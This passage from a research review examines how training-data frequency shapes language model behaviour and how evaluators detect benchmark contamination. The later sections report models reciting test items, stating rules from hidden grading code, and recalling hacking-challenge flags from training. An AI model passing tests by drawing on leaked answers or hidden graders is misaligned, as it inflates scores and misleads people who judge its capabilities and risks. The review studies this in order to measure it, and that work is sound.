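Term counts can also reveal when a model is using a shortcut instead of the method. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* tracks this during training with questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil is about 15 times larger, but OLMo 2's pretraining corpus mentions France about 212 million times and Brazil 67 million. A model will answer France if it picks either the name it has seen more often or the country listed first in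 the question.

To tell these strategies apart, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts which country the language model will choose. Its inputs are the ratio of the two countries' counts up to that point in training, a general preference for the first or last name in the question, and the ratio of the true areas. They then removed one input at a time. If the predictions became much worse without the counts, for instance, the language model was probably relying on familiarity.

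The strategies usually appeared in the same order, starting with familiarity. At the earliest public checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, after 9 billion tokens, familiarity best explained the model's answers on 15 of 18 versions of the task. The versions cover nine comparisons, such as area or year of birth, each asked in both directions. The 15 included eight of the nine that ask for the smaller value, where the familiar name is usually wrong, so the model wasn't just showing partial knowledge of the answers. A preference for one position in the question tended to come next, and correct comparison last, if at all. For country area, the 32-billion-parameter model reached correct comparison after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never did.

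The researchers also trained small models (163 million parameters) on web text mixed with sentences that compare countries correctly. The familiarity phase was almost identical whether these sentences made up none of the data or 1 percent of it. The models learned to compare countries correctly when the sentences made up 0.1 percent of the data, but not when they made up 0.01 percent. When the researchers chose web text that mentioned the countries about equally often, the familiarity phase weakened and correct comparison came earlier. This is causal evidence that uneven counts encourage the shortcut, though the change of text also changed the topics in the training data.

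Counts of country names predict a model's answers best early in training, before it can do the task. Even late in training, the small models were still somewhat more accurate when the right answer was the more common name. Choosing the more common name can also produce a respectable score, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation between the logarithms of area and count is 0.62). An evaluator can check for this shortcut by including enough questions where the more common name is wrong.

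### Counting linked phrases

Counting single terms ignores the connection between a problem and its answer. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) tried to capture it in *Generalization v.s. Memorization* by pairing n-grams from a task's input with n-grams from its output. They formed every possible pair in a set of solved examples and kept those whose embeddings were similar enough. In translation, this might pair "red wine" with "vin rouge".

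They then counted the documents in the Pile that contain both phrases, however far apart, and turned the counts into a simple "task-gram" language model:

P(output phrase | input phrase) = C(input phrase, output phrase) / C(input phrase)

If 400 documents contain "red wine" and 20 of those also contain "vin rouge", the probability of "vin rouge" given "red wine" is 20 / 400 = 0.05. Wang and colleagues compared these probabilities with the ones that Pythia models assign to the same output phrases. If the phrases fall in a similar order under both sets of probabilities, the model's predictions follow the statistics of its training data. Wang and colleagues call this distributional memorization and measure it with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

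| Task | Rank correlation with the Pile | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Above 0.35 | Correlation rises |
| MMLU, subjects that mostly need knowledge | Above 0.25 | Correlation falls |
| Translation from European languages | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never appear in the Pile |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Not significant | Rankings agree less |

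Wang and colleagues conclude that models answer factual questions largely by memorization, and that translation and mathematics depend more on generalization. The result for factual questions fits the evidence that recall rises with the number of relevant documents. The conclusion about translation and mathematics is weaker, because they infer generalization from a missing correlation, which can also occur when the pairs are badly chosen or the model can't do the task. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5 percent of the GSM8K problems, so their predictions are poor evidence about how a capable model does mathematics.

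Translation quality rose with the number of phrase pairs, even though the models' word choices didn't track the counts. Wang and colleagues suggest that additional relevant text improved a general skill that carries over between languages. The trend is based on only six languages, from Hungarian at the low end to French at the high end, and those languages differ in other ways, such as how closely they resemble English.

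Task-grams work best when an answer contains phrases that tend to appear with the question. They don't help with the slope problem, because the answer "2" has no distinctive connection to the points (2, 3) and (6, 11).

### Which documents changed the answer

Influence functions estimate how much the probability of a model's answer would change if a particular training document had counted slightly more in training. Researchers using them do not have to decide in advance which words matter. They could measure something similar directly by deleting the document and training again, but this would take a new training run for every document.

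The estimate combines three quantities:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L(x, θ) is the model's error when it predicts the text of document x. The gradient ∇f shows how small changes in each weight would affect the answer's probability, and ∇L does the same for the error on the document. Training moves the weights against ∇L, which is why the formula starts with a minus sign. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average error over all the training data curves as the weights change. Its inverse reduces movement in directions where that error curves sharply. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

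An invented model with two weights shows why H matters. Let ∇f = (2, 1) and ∇L = (−1, 3), and suppose the curvature is 1 for the first weight and 4 for the second. Dividing each entry of ∇L by its curvature gives (−1, 0.75), so

I = −(2 × (−1) + 1 × 0.75) = 1.25

Without the curvature, the score would be −(2 × (−1) + 1 × 3) = −1, and the document would seem to have made the answer less likely. The Hessian of a real model with billions of weights is far too large to invert, so researchers approximate it, most commonly with K-FAC and EK-FAC.

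### Slopes, sums and facts

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million documents sampled from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens in total. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. Some reasoning questions asked both models to calculate slopes. The rest asked one model to do two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the other to solve simple equations.

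To check whether the same documents influenced answers to different questions, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two sets of 5 million scores for each pair of questions. In three of the four combinations of model and reasoning task, a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type, even when the numbers were different. The correlation was strongest for slope problems in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed almost no correlation. We would expect this if a page about slopes helps with any slope problem, but a page about Mount Everest helps only with questions about that mountain.

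Some of the correlation came from how the models formatted their steps. To see if superficial similarity explained all of it, Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. The lookalike questions mostly showed no correlation.

The researchers also searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these contained the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions and 7.4 percent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. For 13 of the 20 sums, the sample contained the answer to a step in documents outside the top 500, so missing answers do not fully explain the low figures for reasoning.

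Many of the influential documents showed how to do the calculation instead. Pages that show how to calculate a slope were among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. There were only 20 such pages, 7 with code and 13 with equations, and many appeared for several questions. Code was influential for reasoning in general. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected by chance.

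This is the best evidence in these studies that a model can answer using a method it saw in training rather than a stored answer. It covers only simple mathematics that the models could already do well, and it excludes the fine-tuning data. The sample is also a small part of the pretraining data, so it may have missed the most influential documents. Ruis and colleagues think the models are unlikely to depend on rare, unsampled documents for such simple arithmetic, but their experiment can't rule this out.

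### Influence and frequency

An influence score doesn't measure how often a method appears in the training data. If 10,000 pages teach the slope formula, deleting one would barely change the model, so each page might have a low score even though together they taught the skill. The only page containing an obscure fact could have a much higher score. In the study of Command R, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, for the same amount of information in the answer. The 20 slope pages are only those that reached the top 100 for at least one question, and the rest of the sample may include many more.

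Computation is another obstacle. Ranking an entire pretraining corpus for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining the model, which is why Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample and processed their questions in batches. The alternative, retraining without the documents, is practical only for small models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours to train 270 models with 67 million parameters each to check their influence scores.

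### Checking influence scores

The formula assumes that training has settled at a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the error, but developers usually stop before then. The scores can also vary randomly between training runs. Researchers therefore need to test the scores against the effects of actually changing the data.

Ruis and colleagues tested influence scores on fine-tuning data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading questions, then removed 2,000 of them and retrained it from the same starting point. Accuracy was 57 percent after removing random questions and 38 percent after removing the most influential ones. A simpler method that ignores the Hessian was nearly as effective, at 43 percent. The scores therefore identified examples that mattered, but they may not work as well on pretraining data.

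In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on small models they pretrained themselves. They trained one model on all the data, then removed every sentence they could find with a particular property, such as a grammatical pattern or two entities linked by a fact, and trained a second model on the rest. Only the first model got some test items right, presumably because it had learned them from the removed sentences, so they checked whether influence scores for these items pointed to those sentences.

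With the best method for each grammatical pattern, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right property for one pattern, but only 30 percent did for another. A simple keyword search found that second pattern every time. For facts, the best results were 35 percent in one corpus and 26 percent in Wikipedia. If the Wikipedia model answered a question about Paris and France, for example, most of the top sentences would typically mention only one of the two.

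However, a sentence without the expected property isn't necessarily a mistake. Dai and colleagues studied 15 grammatical patterns in models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it and trained again. In one pattern, the model must prefer "themselves" to "itself" in sentences like "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", despite the clause in the middle. Among the most influential sentences was a much simpler one without such a clause, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves".

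Removing these indirect examples lowered accuracy for all 15 patterns, by a median of about 12 points more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. On five patterns that were common enough to test, it also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences that did contain the pattern. Direct examples made up a median of 5.7 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences overall, so counting only direct examples would have missed most of the text scored as important. These are tiny models learning grammar, and the proportions may be very different for mathematics or programming in a large model.

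### What the frequency of a skill can mean

Training data can help with a skill even when it has no meaning. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained very small models on sequences such as nested brackets or lists with the repeats removed, then fine-tuned them on other tasks. Training on nested brackets helped a model retrieve an item from a long sequence, probably because matching brackets also requires remembering what came earlier. For multiplication, some of these sequences prepared models better than ordinary web text did. A longer study, *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), also reports gains on two commonsense tests without fine-tuning. A search for the words or topics of those tests would not have found the bracket sequences.

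An estimate of how often a skill appears in training data therefore depends on whether an evaluator counts problems that use the same terms, complete demonstrations of the method, or demonstrations of its separate steps. For the boiling question, the steps are finding the pressure at a given height and finding water's boiling point at that pressure. Training data may include each step thousands of times on different pages without ever including both together.

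For most purposes, complete demonstrations are the most useful unit to count, and an evaluator could estimate their number by sampling. Influence scores for a few questions would show what kinds of pages teach the method, and people could use those pages to write a definition of a demonstration for a language model judge to apply. If the judge found 12 demonstrations of the slope formula in 100,000 random documents, the estimate for a corpus of a billion documents would be about 120,000, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 62,000 to 210,000 before correcting for the judge's mistakes. None of the studies above made such a count.

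Counts of specific terms are easier to obtain, but a low count doesn't show that the model never saw the procedure. For example, a corpus may explain slopes on thousands of pages without ever including the points (2, 3) and (6, 11) together. A high count doesn't show that the model learned the procedure either. OLMo 2's corpus mentions France more than 200 million times, but the two smallest models never learned to compare France's area with Brazil's.

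## What can be inferred when the training data is secret

The developers of the leading models don't publish their training data, so an evaluator has to estimate a model's exposure to a skill from indirect evidence. The table lists the main kinds of evidence and the assumption behind each.

| Evidence | What the evaluator needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Counts in a proxy corpus | An open corpus | The secret corpus has a similar mix of text |
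| Signs of frequency in the weights | The model's weights | Frequency leaves the same signs in every model |
| Membership tests | The probabilities the model gives to a text | Training text is easier to predict than comparable new text |
| Recited test material | The model's answers | The model couldn't have produced the material without training on it |
| Scores on old and new tasks | Tasks published after training | The old and new tasks are equally hard |

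### Searching an open corpus instead

A count in a proxy corpus is useful if the secret corpus contains the same things in roughly the same proportions. This seems to hold for well-known facts, since Kandpal and colleagues' trivia questions, ranked by count, came in nearly the same order in five different corpora. It can fail for exact sentences. Nik Khah counted how often 747 sentences from the middle of six well-known novels appear in the Pile and in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, and the rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15. One sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about ten times in the Pile and a hundred times in the OLMo 2 corpus, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared 14 times in the Pile and 5 times in the OLMo 2 corpus.

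These results are compatible. Many unrelated pages repeat a well-known fact, but a sentence from the middle of a book appears mostly in copies of that book, so its count depends on how many copies of the book each corpus includes. The trivia counts also ranged from a few documents to many thousands, whereas a typical sentence had tens of copies. A proxy corpus can probably distinguish a fact that appears in 10 documents from one that appears in 10,000, but it may not distinguish 20 from 100.

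Proxy counts can still help explain the behaviour of models with secret corpora. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026, *Blind Men and the Elephant*) built 1,094 questions about facts on which web pages disagree. For example, some pages give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. They asked 32 models the questions without giving them any sources, then counted the documents that supported each version in a public web corpus. When the count for the less common version was one standard deviation higher, models gave both versions about 15 percentage points more often. A higher count for the more common version mainly helped models give at least one version.

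Pan and colleagues searched only pages that a standard quality filter would reject, partly because developers are less likely to give such pages extra weight. But a developer with a similar filter would have removed those pages. The counts probably work because they reflect what the wider web contains, not because the models trained on those documents, so Pan and colleagues treat their results as associations.

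An open crawl is a poor guide to data that developers buy or create. It leaves out licensed books and journals, private code and problems written by paid experts. It also misses synthetic text made for a particular model, which can contain reworded test items, as the model-written CodeAlpaca dataset did. Nor does a crawl show whether a developer trained a model on hacking or biology tasks during reinforcement learning. Half of ZebraLogic was in one of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning datasets, and searching only web pages would not have found that copy.

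Even for text that both corpora contain, the crawl shows the number of copies but not the number of passes. Suppose a laboratory method takes up 1 in 100 tokens of scientific papers and 1 in 10,000 tokens of everything else. If papers make up 5 percent of the training mix, the method's share of all tokens is

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0006

If papers make up 20 percent, the share is about 0.0021, or 3.5 times as much, even though both developers started from the same documents.

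An evaluator can check how much the unknown training mixture matters by trying several. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, did this for Qwen3.8, whose developer has not disclosed even the amount of training text. They estimated how often the tokens the model uses to spell out rare characters byte by byte appeared in the training data. They counted these tokens in 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages and weighted the results by six assumed mixtures. The tokens made up between 0.15 and 0.27 percent of the total in five of the mixtures, and 0.66 percent in the sixth, which gave 10 percent of the text to 22 less common languages.

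The effect was larger for MiniCPM5-2B, whose vocabulary covers fewer scripts, with a range of 0.64 to 5.3 percent. Specialised skills may be similarly sensitive to the mixture if most of the text that teaches them comes from a few sources. Evaluators should therefore report a range of estimates unless they have good evidence of which mixture the developer used.

### Reading frequency from the weights

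When a developer publishes a model's weights but not its data, researchers can look for signs of frequency inside the model. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", which have a subject, a relation and an object. A model gets from the subject to the object through many layers of non-linear calculation. For some relations, though, a single linear formula gives nearly the same result:

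o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the list of numbers that represents the subject at a middle layer, and o is the list from which the model predicts the object. W and b stay the same for the whole relation. The researchers estimate them from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s affect o. To test the formula, they use it to edit the representation of Miles Davis so that the model answers "guitar" instead. The causality score is the share of edits that work.

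In OLMo-7B, the causality score correlated at 0.82 with the average co-occurrence count of the relation's subjects and objects. Relations were almost perfectly linear once their pairs appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter whether the pairs appeared early or late in training.

Merullo and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict counts from these linearity scores and the probability the language model gives to the correct answer. They tested the statistical model on relations it had not been trained on. For objects such as "trumpet", about 70 percent of predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count. Without the linearity scores, that share was about 30 percentage points lower.

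To use the method on secret data, a researcher would have to fit it on an open model and apply it to a different one. When Merullo and colleagues fitted it on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J, 65 percent of the object predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 31 percent for guessing the average. In the reverse direction, the figures were 49 and 41 percent.

A factor of ten is a loose standard. If the method predicts 1,000, the true count could be 100 or 10,000 and the prediction would still qualify. On the TriviaQA curve for BLOOM, that is the difference between about 35 and 55 percent accuracy. Some errors were much larger:

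| Question put to GPT-J | Object | Predicted count | True count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which constellation is Arcturus in? | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 | 346 times too high |
| Who is Prince William's mother? | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 | 4.6 times too low |
| Who is Prince Harry's mother? | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 | 207 times too low |

The last two rows are estimates for the same person, so the choice of question alone changed the result by a factor of more than 40.

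Evaluators need co-occurrence counts more than single-term counts, because co-occurrence predicts recall better. The method is weaker at predicting co-occurrence counts than single-term counts. On GPT-J, 76 percent of its predictions for pairs were within a factor of ten, compared with 57 percent for guessing the average. On OLMo-7B, the figures were 68 percent and 67 percent. Guessing the average does well because most pair counts are close together.

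A low linearity score also doesn't mean a model lacks the knowledge. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, even though the causality score was only 44 percent and the pairs had appeared together about 21 times on average. The method applies only to facts with a subject and an object, so it can't estimate exposure to a procedure such as working out a boiling point from air pressure.

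Zhang and colleagues used a simpler sign of frequency. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and training changes the embedding when the token appears. The embedding's length as a vector, called its norm, tends to increase with the token's frequency. Some entries in the vocabulary are never used, so their norms provide a baseline for zero exposure. The researchers had already estimated from public text how common ordinary tokens are, so they could use those tokens to get a curve for converting norms to frequencies.

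The method was good at detecting zero exposure. Thirteen byte values can't occur in valid text. Among the bytes used for rare characters, these thirteen were the only ones whose embeddings looked untrained in all four models. Frequencies above zero were harder to estimate. For the bytes that did occur, the table compares the typical frequency estimated from embedding norms with the typical frequency in public text.

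| Model | Estimate from the norms |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | About 11 percent lower |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Lower by a factor of 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Lower by a factor of about 50 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | Lower by a factor of about 60 |

The large errors arise because the norm rises with frequency but then falls for the most common tokens, so the same norm can correspond to two very different frequencies. The turning point differs between models, even between the two Qwen models, which share a vocabulary. The estimates from public text also depend on an assumed mixture, so the close match for MiniMax doesn't show that either estimate is correct.

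A token is also a much smaller unit than a skill. A norm might show that a technical term hardly appeared in the training data, but only if the term is a single token, and it wouldn't show whether the data explained how to do anything. Both methods require the weights, so neither works on models that outsiders can use only through a chat window or an API.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

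Researchers use a membership test to judge whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training makes a model better at predicting the text it trains on, so the usual sign of membership is a low loss. The loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. Researchers often summarise the results as an AUC, the chance that a random text from the training data has a lower loss than a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

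Most studies have had to guess which texts were in the training data. Nik Khah instead used infini-gram to count exact copies in the corpus, then tested the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on sentences from the six novels. For comparison, Nik Khah mostly used sentences from the same books with one word changed, such as "cottage" for "house", and checked that the corpus contained no exact copies of them.

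| Copies of the original sentence | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines (median about 1,200) | 0.83 |

The test was only slightly better than chance for sentences with fewer than 1,000 copies, and it didn't improve as the number of copies rose. It did much better on twelve famous lines, such as the openings of novels, but with so few lines the 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.65 to 0.98.

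This is only tentative evidence that a text needs about 1,000 copies before it can be detected from the loss, because famous lines differ from ordinary sentences in other ways. People quote parts of them, parody them and discuss them, which an exact-match count misses. Some may also be easier to predict.

To separate the effect of copies from these differences, Nik Khah measured each sentence's loss under two models, an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model, the latter trained on the Pile. If a sentence has more copies in OLMo 2's corpus than in the Pile, it should be easier for the OLMo 2 model to predict. Because both losses are for the same sentence, the effects of its length and quality largely cancel out. Nik Khah also compared sentences only with others from the same novel, in case one model family was better at predicting a particular author's style.

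For models with about 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.08. The sign is as expected, but copies explain less than 1 percent of the variation. The same comparison is inconclusive for the twelve famous lines, because all of them are more common in OLMo 2's corpus and the ratio between the two counts varies much less. Exposure therefore had little measurable effect in the sentences where Nik Khah could isolate it, and the strong signal elsewhere could have come from fame.

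A poor choice of comparison texts can also create a false signal. The OLMo 2 models predicted the original sentence better than its edited version in more than 90 percent of pairs, but the difference was about the same whether the original had one copy or a hundred, which suggests that memory was not the main cause. An author's word usually fits the sentence better than a substitute, so a model might predict it better even without having seen the book. For the same famous lines, replacing the edited sentences with newly written modern prose raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.94. An evaluator who compares published test questions with quickly written substitutes could likewise mistake a difference in the writing for evidence that the model had seen the questions.

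These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and larger models memorise more. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the preference for the original wording did increase with the number of copies when the famous lines were included. Membership tests may therefore work better on larger models. On current evidence, a model's loss on a test question, whether low or normal, is only a weak indication of whether it trained on that question.

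### SWE-bench Verified

A model's answers are stronger evidence of what was in its training data when they contain details it could hardly have worked out. Such details were part of the reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model has to change the project's code to pass tests it can't see.

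OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) linked the benchmark to the company's Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking dangerous capabilities. A model's ability to complete software engineering tasks on its own was a key component of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. An inflated score could therefore have affected risk judgements as well as product comparisons.

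OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests as one of two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious problems in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. The faulty tasks make up at least 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model relying only on the descriptions might struggle to score much above 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

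The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over up to 15 turns each. All three models reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash received only the task's ID and reproduced the corrected line of code along with details of the description. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so a separate judge checked that its questions hadn't revealed too much.

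GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the Django project, required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't specify. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. A faulty test can therefore help detect exposure, because a model is unlikely to pass it without prior knowledge. But that knowledge may have come from Django's release notes instead of the benchmark, and a programmer who knew Django well would have the same advantage.

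OpenAI's investigation establishes that the models were exposed to some of the 500 tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many they could reproduce or how much lower their scores would be without those tasks. Contamination inflates the score, while faulty tests lower it by rejecting correct solutions, so correcting for only one of these problems could make the estimate of a model's ability worse.

### Altered tasks and hidden rules

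Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, measured similar behaviour in newer models. They first compared scores on 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark with scores on altered versions from MaxxBench, which changes a task's requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8 percent of the original tasks and 68 percent of the altered ones, a drop of 15.8 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped 13.3 points, from 75.8 to 62.5 percent.

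Qin and colleagues suggest that the models overfit to familiar tasks. However, the altered tasks may also be harder, for instance if a new requirement conflicts with how the project normally works, and the study has no human scores to check this. Training on similar tasks, without using the test itself, could also cause such a drop. Even if familiarity explains the whole drop, both models still solved more than 60 percent of the altered tasks.

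They also searched Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, for cases in which a model stated a rule that appeared only in a test's hidden grading code. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the task's instructions, the model's list included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions don't mention any.

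An automated judge found at least one such rule for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for an earlier model, Kimi K3. When the models solved the tasks normally, the counts were 9 of 63 for the newer model and 1 of 63 for Kimi K3.

Some of these rules may be good guesses. Music textbooks give standard vocal ranges, for example, which makes the chorale weaker evidence. A more capable model might also better predict what a test will check, which could explain part of the gap between the two models. Schaeffer and Räuker, whose study Qin and colleagues replicated, have more convincing evidence. They edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

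### Models that recite the test

The clearest evidence of exposure came from base models, which have been pretrained but not yet turned into assistants. Qin and colleagues gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. It also reproduced a typo ("examble") from HumanEval.

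The table shows the percentage of items that each base model reproduced in full, including the question, any answer choices and the correct answer.

| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | Hy3-preview | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python problems) | 96.3 | 73.8 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
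| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 34.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model is very unlikely to reproduce a long question and its answer by chance, but there can be exceptions. WinoGrande, a commonsense test, contains pairs of sentences that differ by one word. A model given one sentence can often write the other without having trained on it, and all four models appeared to recite 12 to 15 percent of that test.

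Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores, counting every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This overcorrects, because a model might have solved some of the recited items anyway, so the adjusted score is best treated as a lower bound. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, fell from 100 to 3.7 percent, but a model that does well on other programming tests could probably solve more of such short problems than that without reciting answers.

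If a model can recite a test item, the item was in its training data, but recitation doesn't show how often. Failure to recite is much weaker evidence that the item was absent. A model may have trained on a text without being able to reproduce it, and a semantic duplicate can raise its score without containing any of the test's wording. Someone could run the same check on WMDP, whose questions are public, and publish only the percentage recited. For tests of procedures, though, the most useful training texts may never mention the test.

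### Archived and live hacking contests

Another approach is to compare a model's performance on tasks that were public before it was trained with its performance on tasks that were still unpublished then. *CTFusion* made this comparison for hacking. Agents scored 14.4 percent on archived challenges and 6.3 percent on challenges from five live online contests in 2025. To avoid distorting the contest rankings, the researchers entered all the agents as one team and submitted only the first correct answer to each challenge.

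They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two agent programs. Agents had three attempts at each challenge, with a budget of about $3 per attempt. All six combinations did two to three times as well on the archived challenges. Exposure to published solutions could explain this.

However, the gap could also appear if the archive simply contained more easy challenges. Suppose an agent has seen none of the challenges before, and solves 20 percent of the easy ones and 2 percent of the hard ones. If 69 percent of the archive is easy, it scores

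0.69 × 20 + 0.31 × 2 ≈ 14.4 percent

If only 24 percent of the live challenges are easy, the model would score about 6.3 percent on the live set as a whole, and differences in difficulty alone would produce the whole gap.

The researchers compared the difficulty of the two groups using ratings from CTFtime, a website that tracks hacking contests, and found them broadly similar. But CTFtime rates whole contests, and two with the same rating could have very different numbers of challenges easy enough for an agent that solves only one in ten. The samples are also small. Judging by the percentages, each combination solved between 9 and 17 of 176 live challenges. The researchers describe their evidence as suggestive.

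In another experiment, the researchers told agents not to use anything they already knew about the specific challenge they were given. Across two models, the number of archived challenges solved fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers attribute much of this drop to contamination, but a model may not be able to ignore what it has learned, and the instruction may have discouraged it from using general knowledge about security.

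Records of the agents' actions can provide more direct evidence. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,435 attempts by six newer models at 240 challenges from existing benchmarks. In 127 cases, the flag (the hidden string that solves the challenge) first appeared in the agent's reasoning, not in a tool's output. Reviewers concluded that the agents had worked out 115 of these flags and recalled 9 from training.

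This suggests that agents rarely succeed by remembering the flag itself. But if an agent remembers the method from a published solution and carries it out, that counts as a genuine success in the audit. We can therefore infer little about exposure to procedures from Milner and colleagues' results.

A better comparison would match archived and live challenges by the share of human teams that solved them. Researchers could also use the same challenges to compare models trained before the solutions became public with models trained after.

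### Evidence against a large leakage effect

*What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this second kind of comparison using general-knowledge and reasoning tests. It uses eight 4-billion-parameter models of the same design, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. If copies of a test spread across the web after its release, models trained on later pages should predict the correct answers better.

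Later models might do better for other reasons, so Su and colleagues used tests released in different years to separate the effect of a release from the general trend. In simplified form, the calculation is

leakage effect = change in loss for the released test − change in loss for other tests over the same period

Suppose the loss on one test's answers falls by 0.10 after its release, while the loss on the other tests falls by 0.08. The estimated leakage effect is −0.10 − (−0.08) = −0.02, where a negative number means the answers became easier to predict.

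The study found no sign of leakage. The loss on correct answers was slightly higher (by 0.016) after a test's release, and the models' preference for the correct answer over the wrong ones did not detectably increase. The researchers also searched a 55-billion-token sample of web text from the same years. Only about 2 to 3 percent of the questions in the groups they compared had any overlap with the sample, mostly with source pages such as WikiHow articles.

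Because the questions stay the same, a difference in difficulty can't explain this result, though it might explain the one in *CTFusion*. But the models are small and were trained on general web pages, not on the curated datasets that have sometimes included entire tests. Nik Khah's results also suggest that a few copies of a text barely affect a small model's loss. Su and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against a large leakage effect in models like theirs, but much weaker evidence about the leading models.

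If leaked questions were the main reason for rising scores, models should take longer to reach the top of private benchmarks than public ones. If they took equally long, leaks would be a less likely explanation for high scores in general. Models could still have been exposed to the skills involved, because a developer can train on similar tasks without seeing the private ones. Private and public benchmarks may also differ in difficulty.

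Evaluators could also build a task that has no prepared solution to leak. For example, they could set up a simulated company network with strengthened security and no deliberately planted way in. A model that broke in couldn't have recalled a planned solution. It would probably have encountered many of the individual techniques in training, but the test wouldn't show which ones or how often.

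## Experiments that change how often a model sees something

Common facts may be easier to learn than rare ones, so an evaluator can't use the correlation between count and recall to estimate the effect of one more exposure. Suppose a model correctly answers 20 percent of questions about facts with 10 copies in its training data, and 50 percent of questions about facts with 100 copies. If it would have correctly answered 30 percent of the second group with only 10 copies of each fact, the extra copies account for 20 points of the 30-point gap. But the evaluator can't observe that 30 percent, because the model was trained on 100 copies of those facts.

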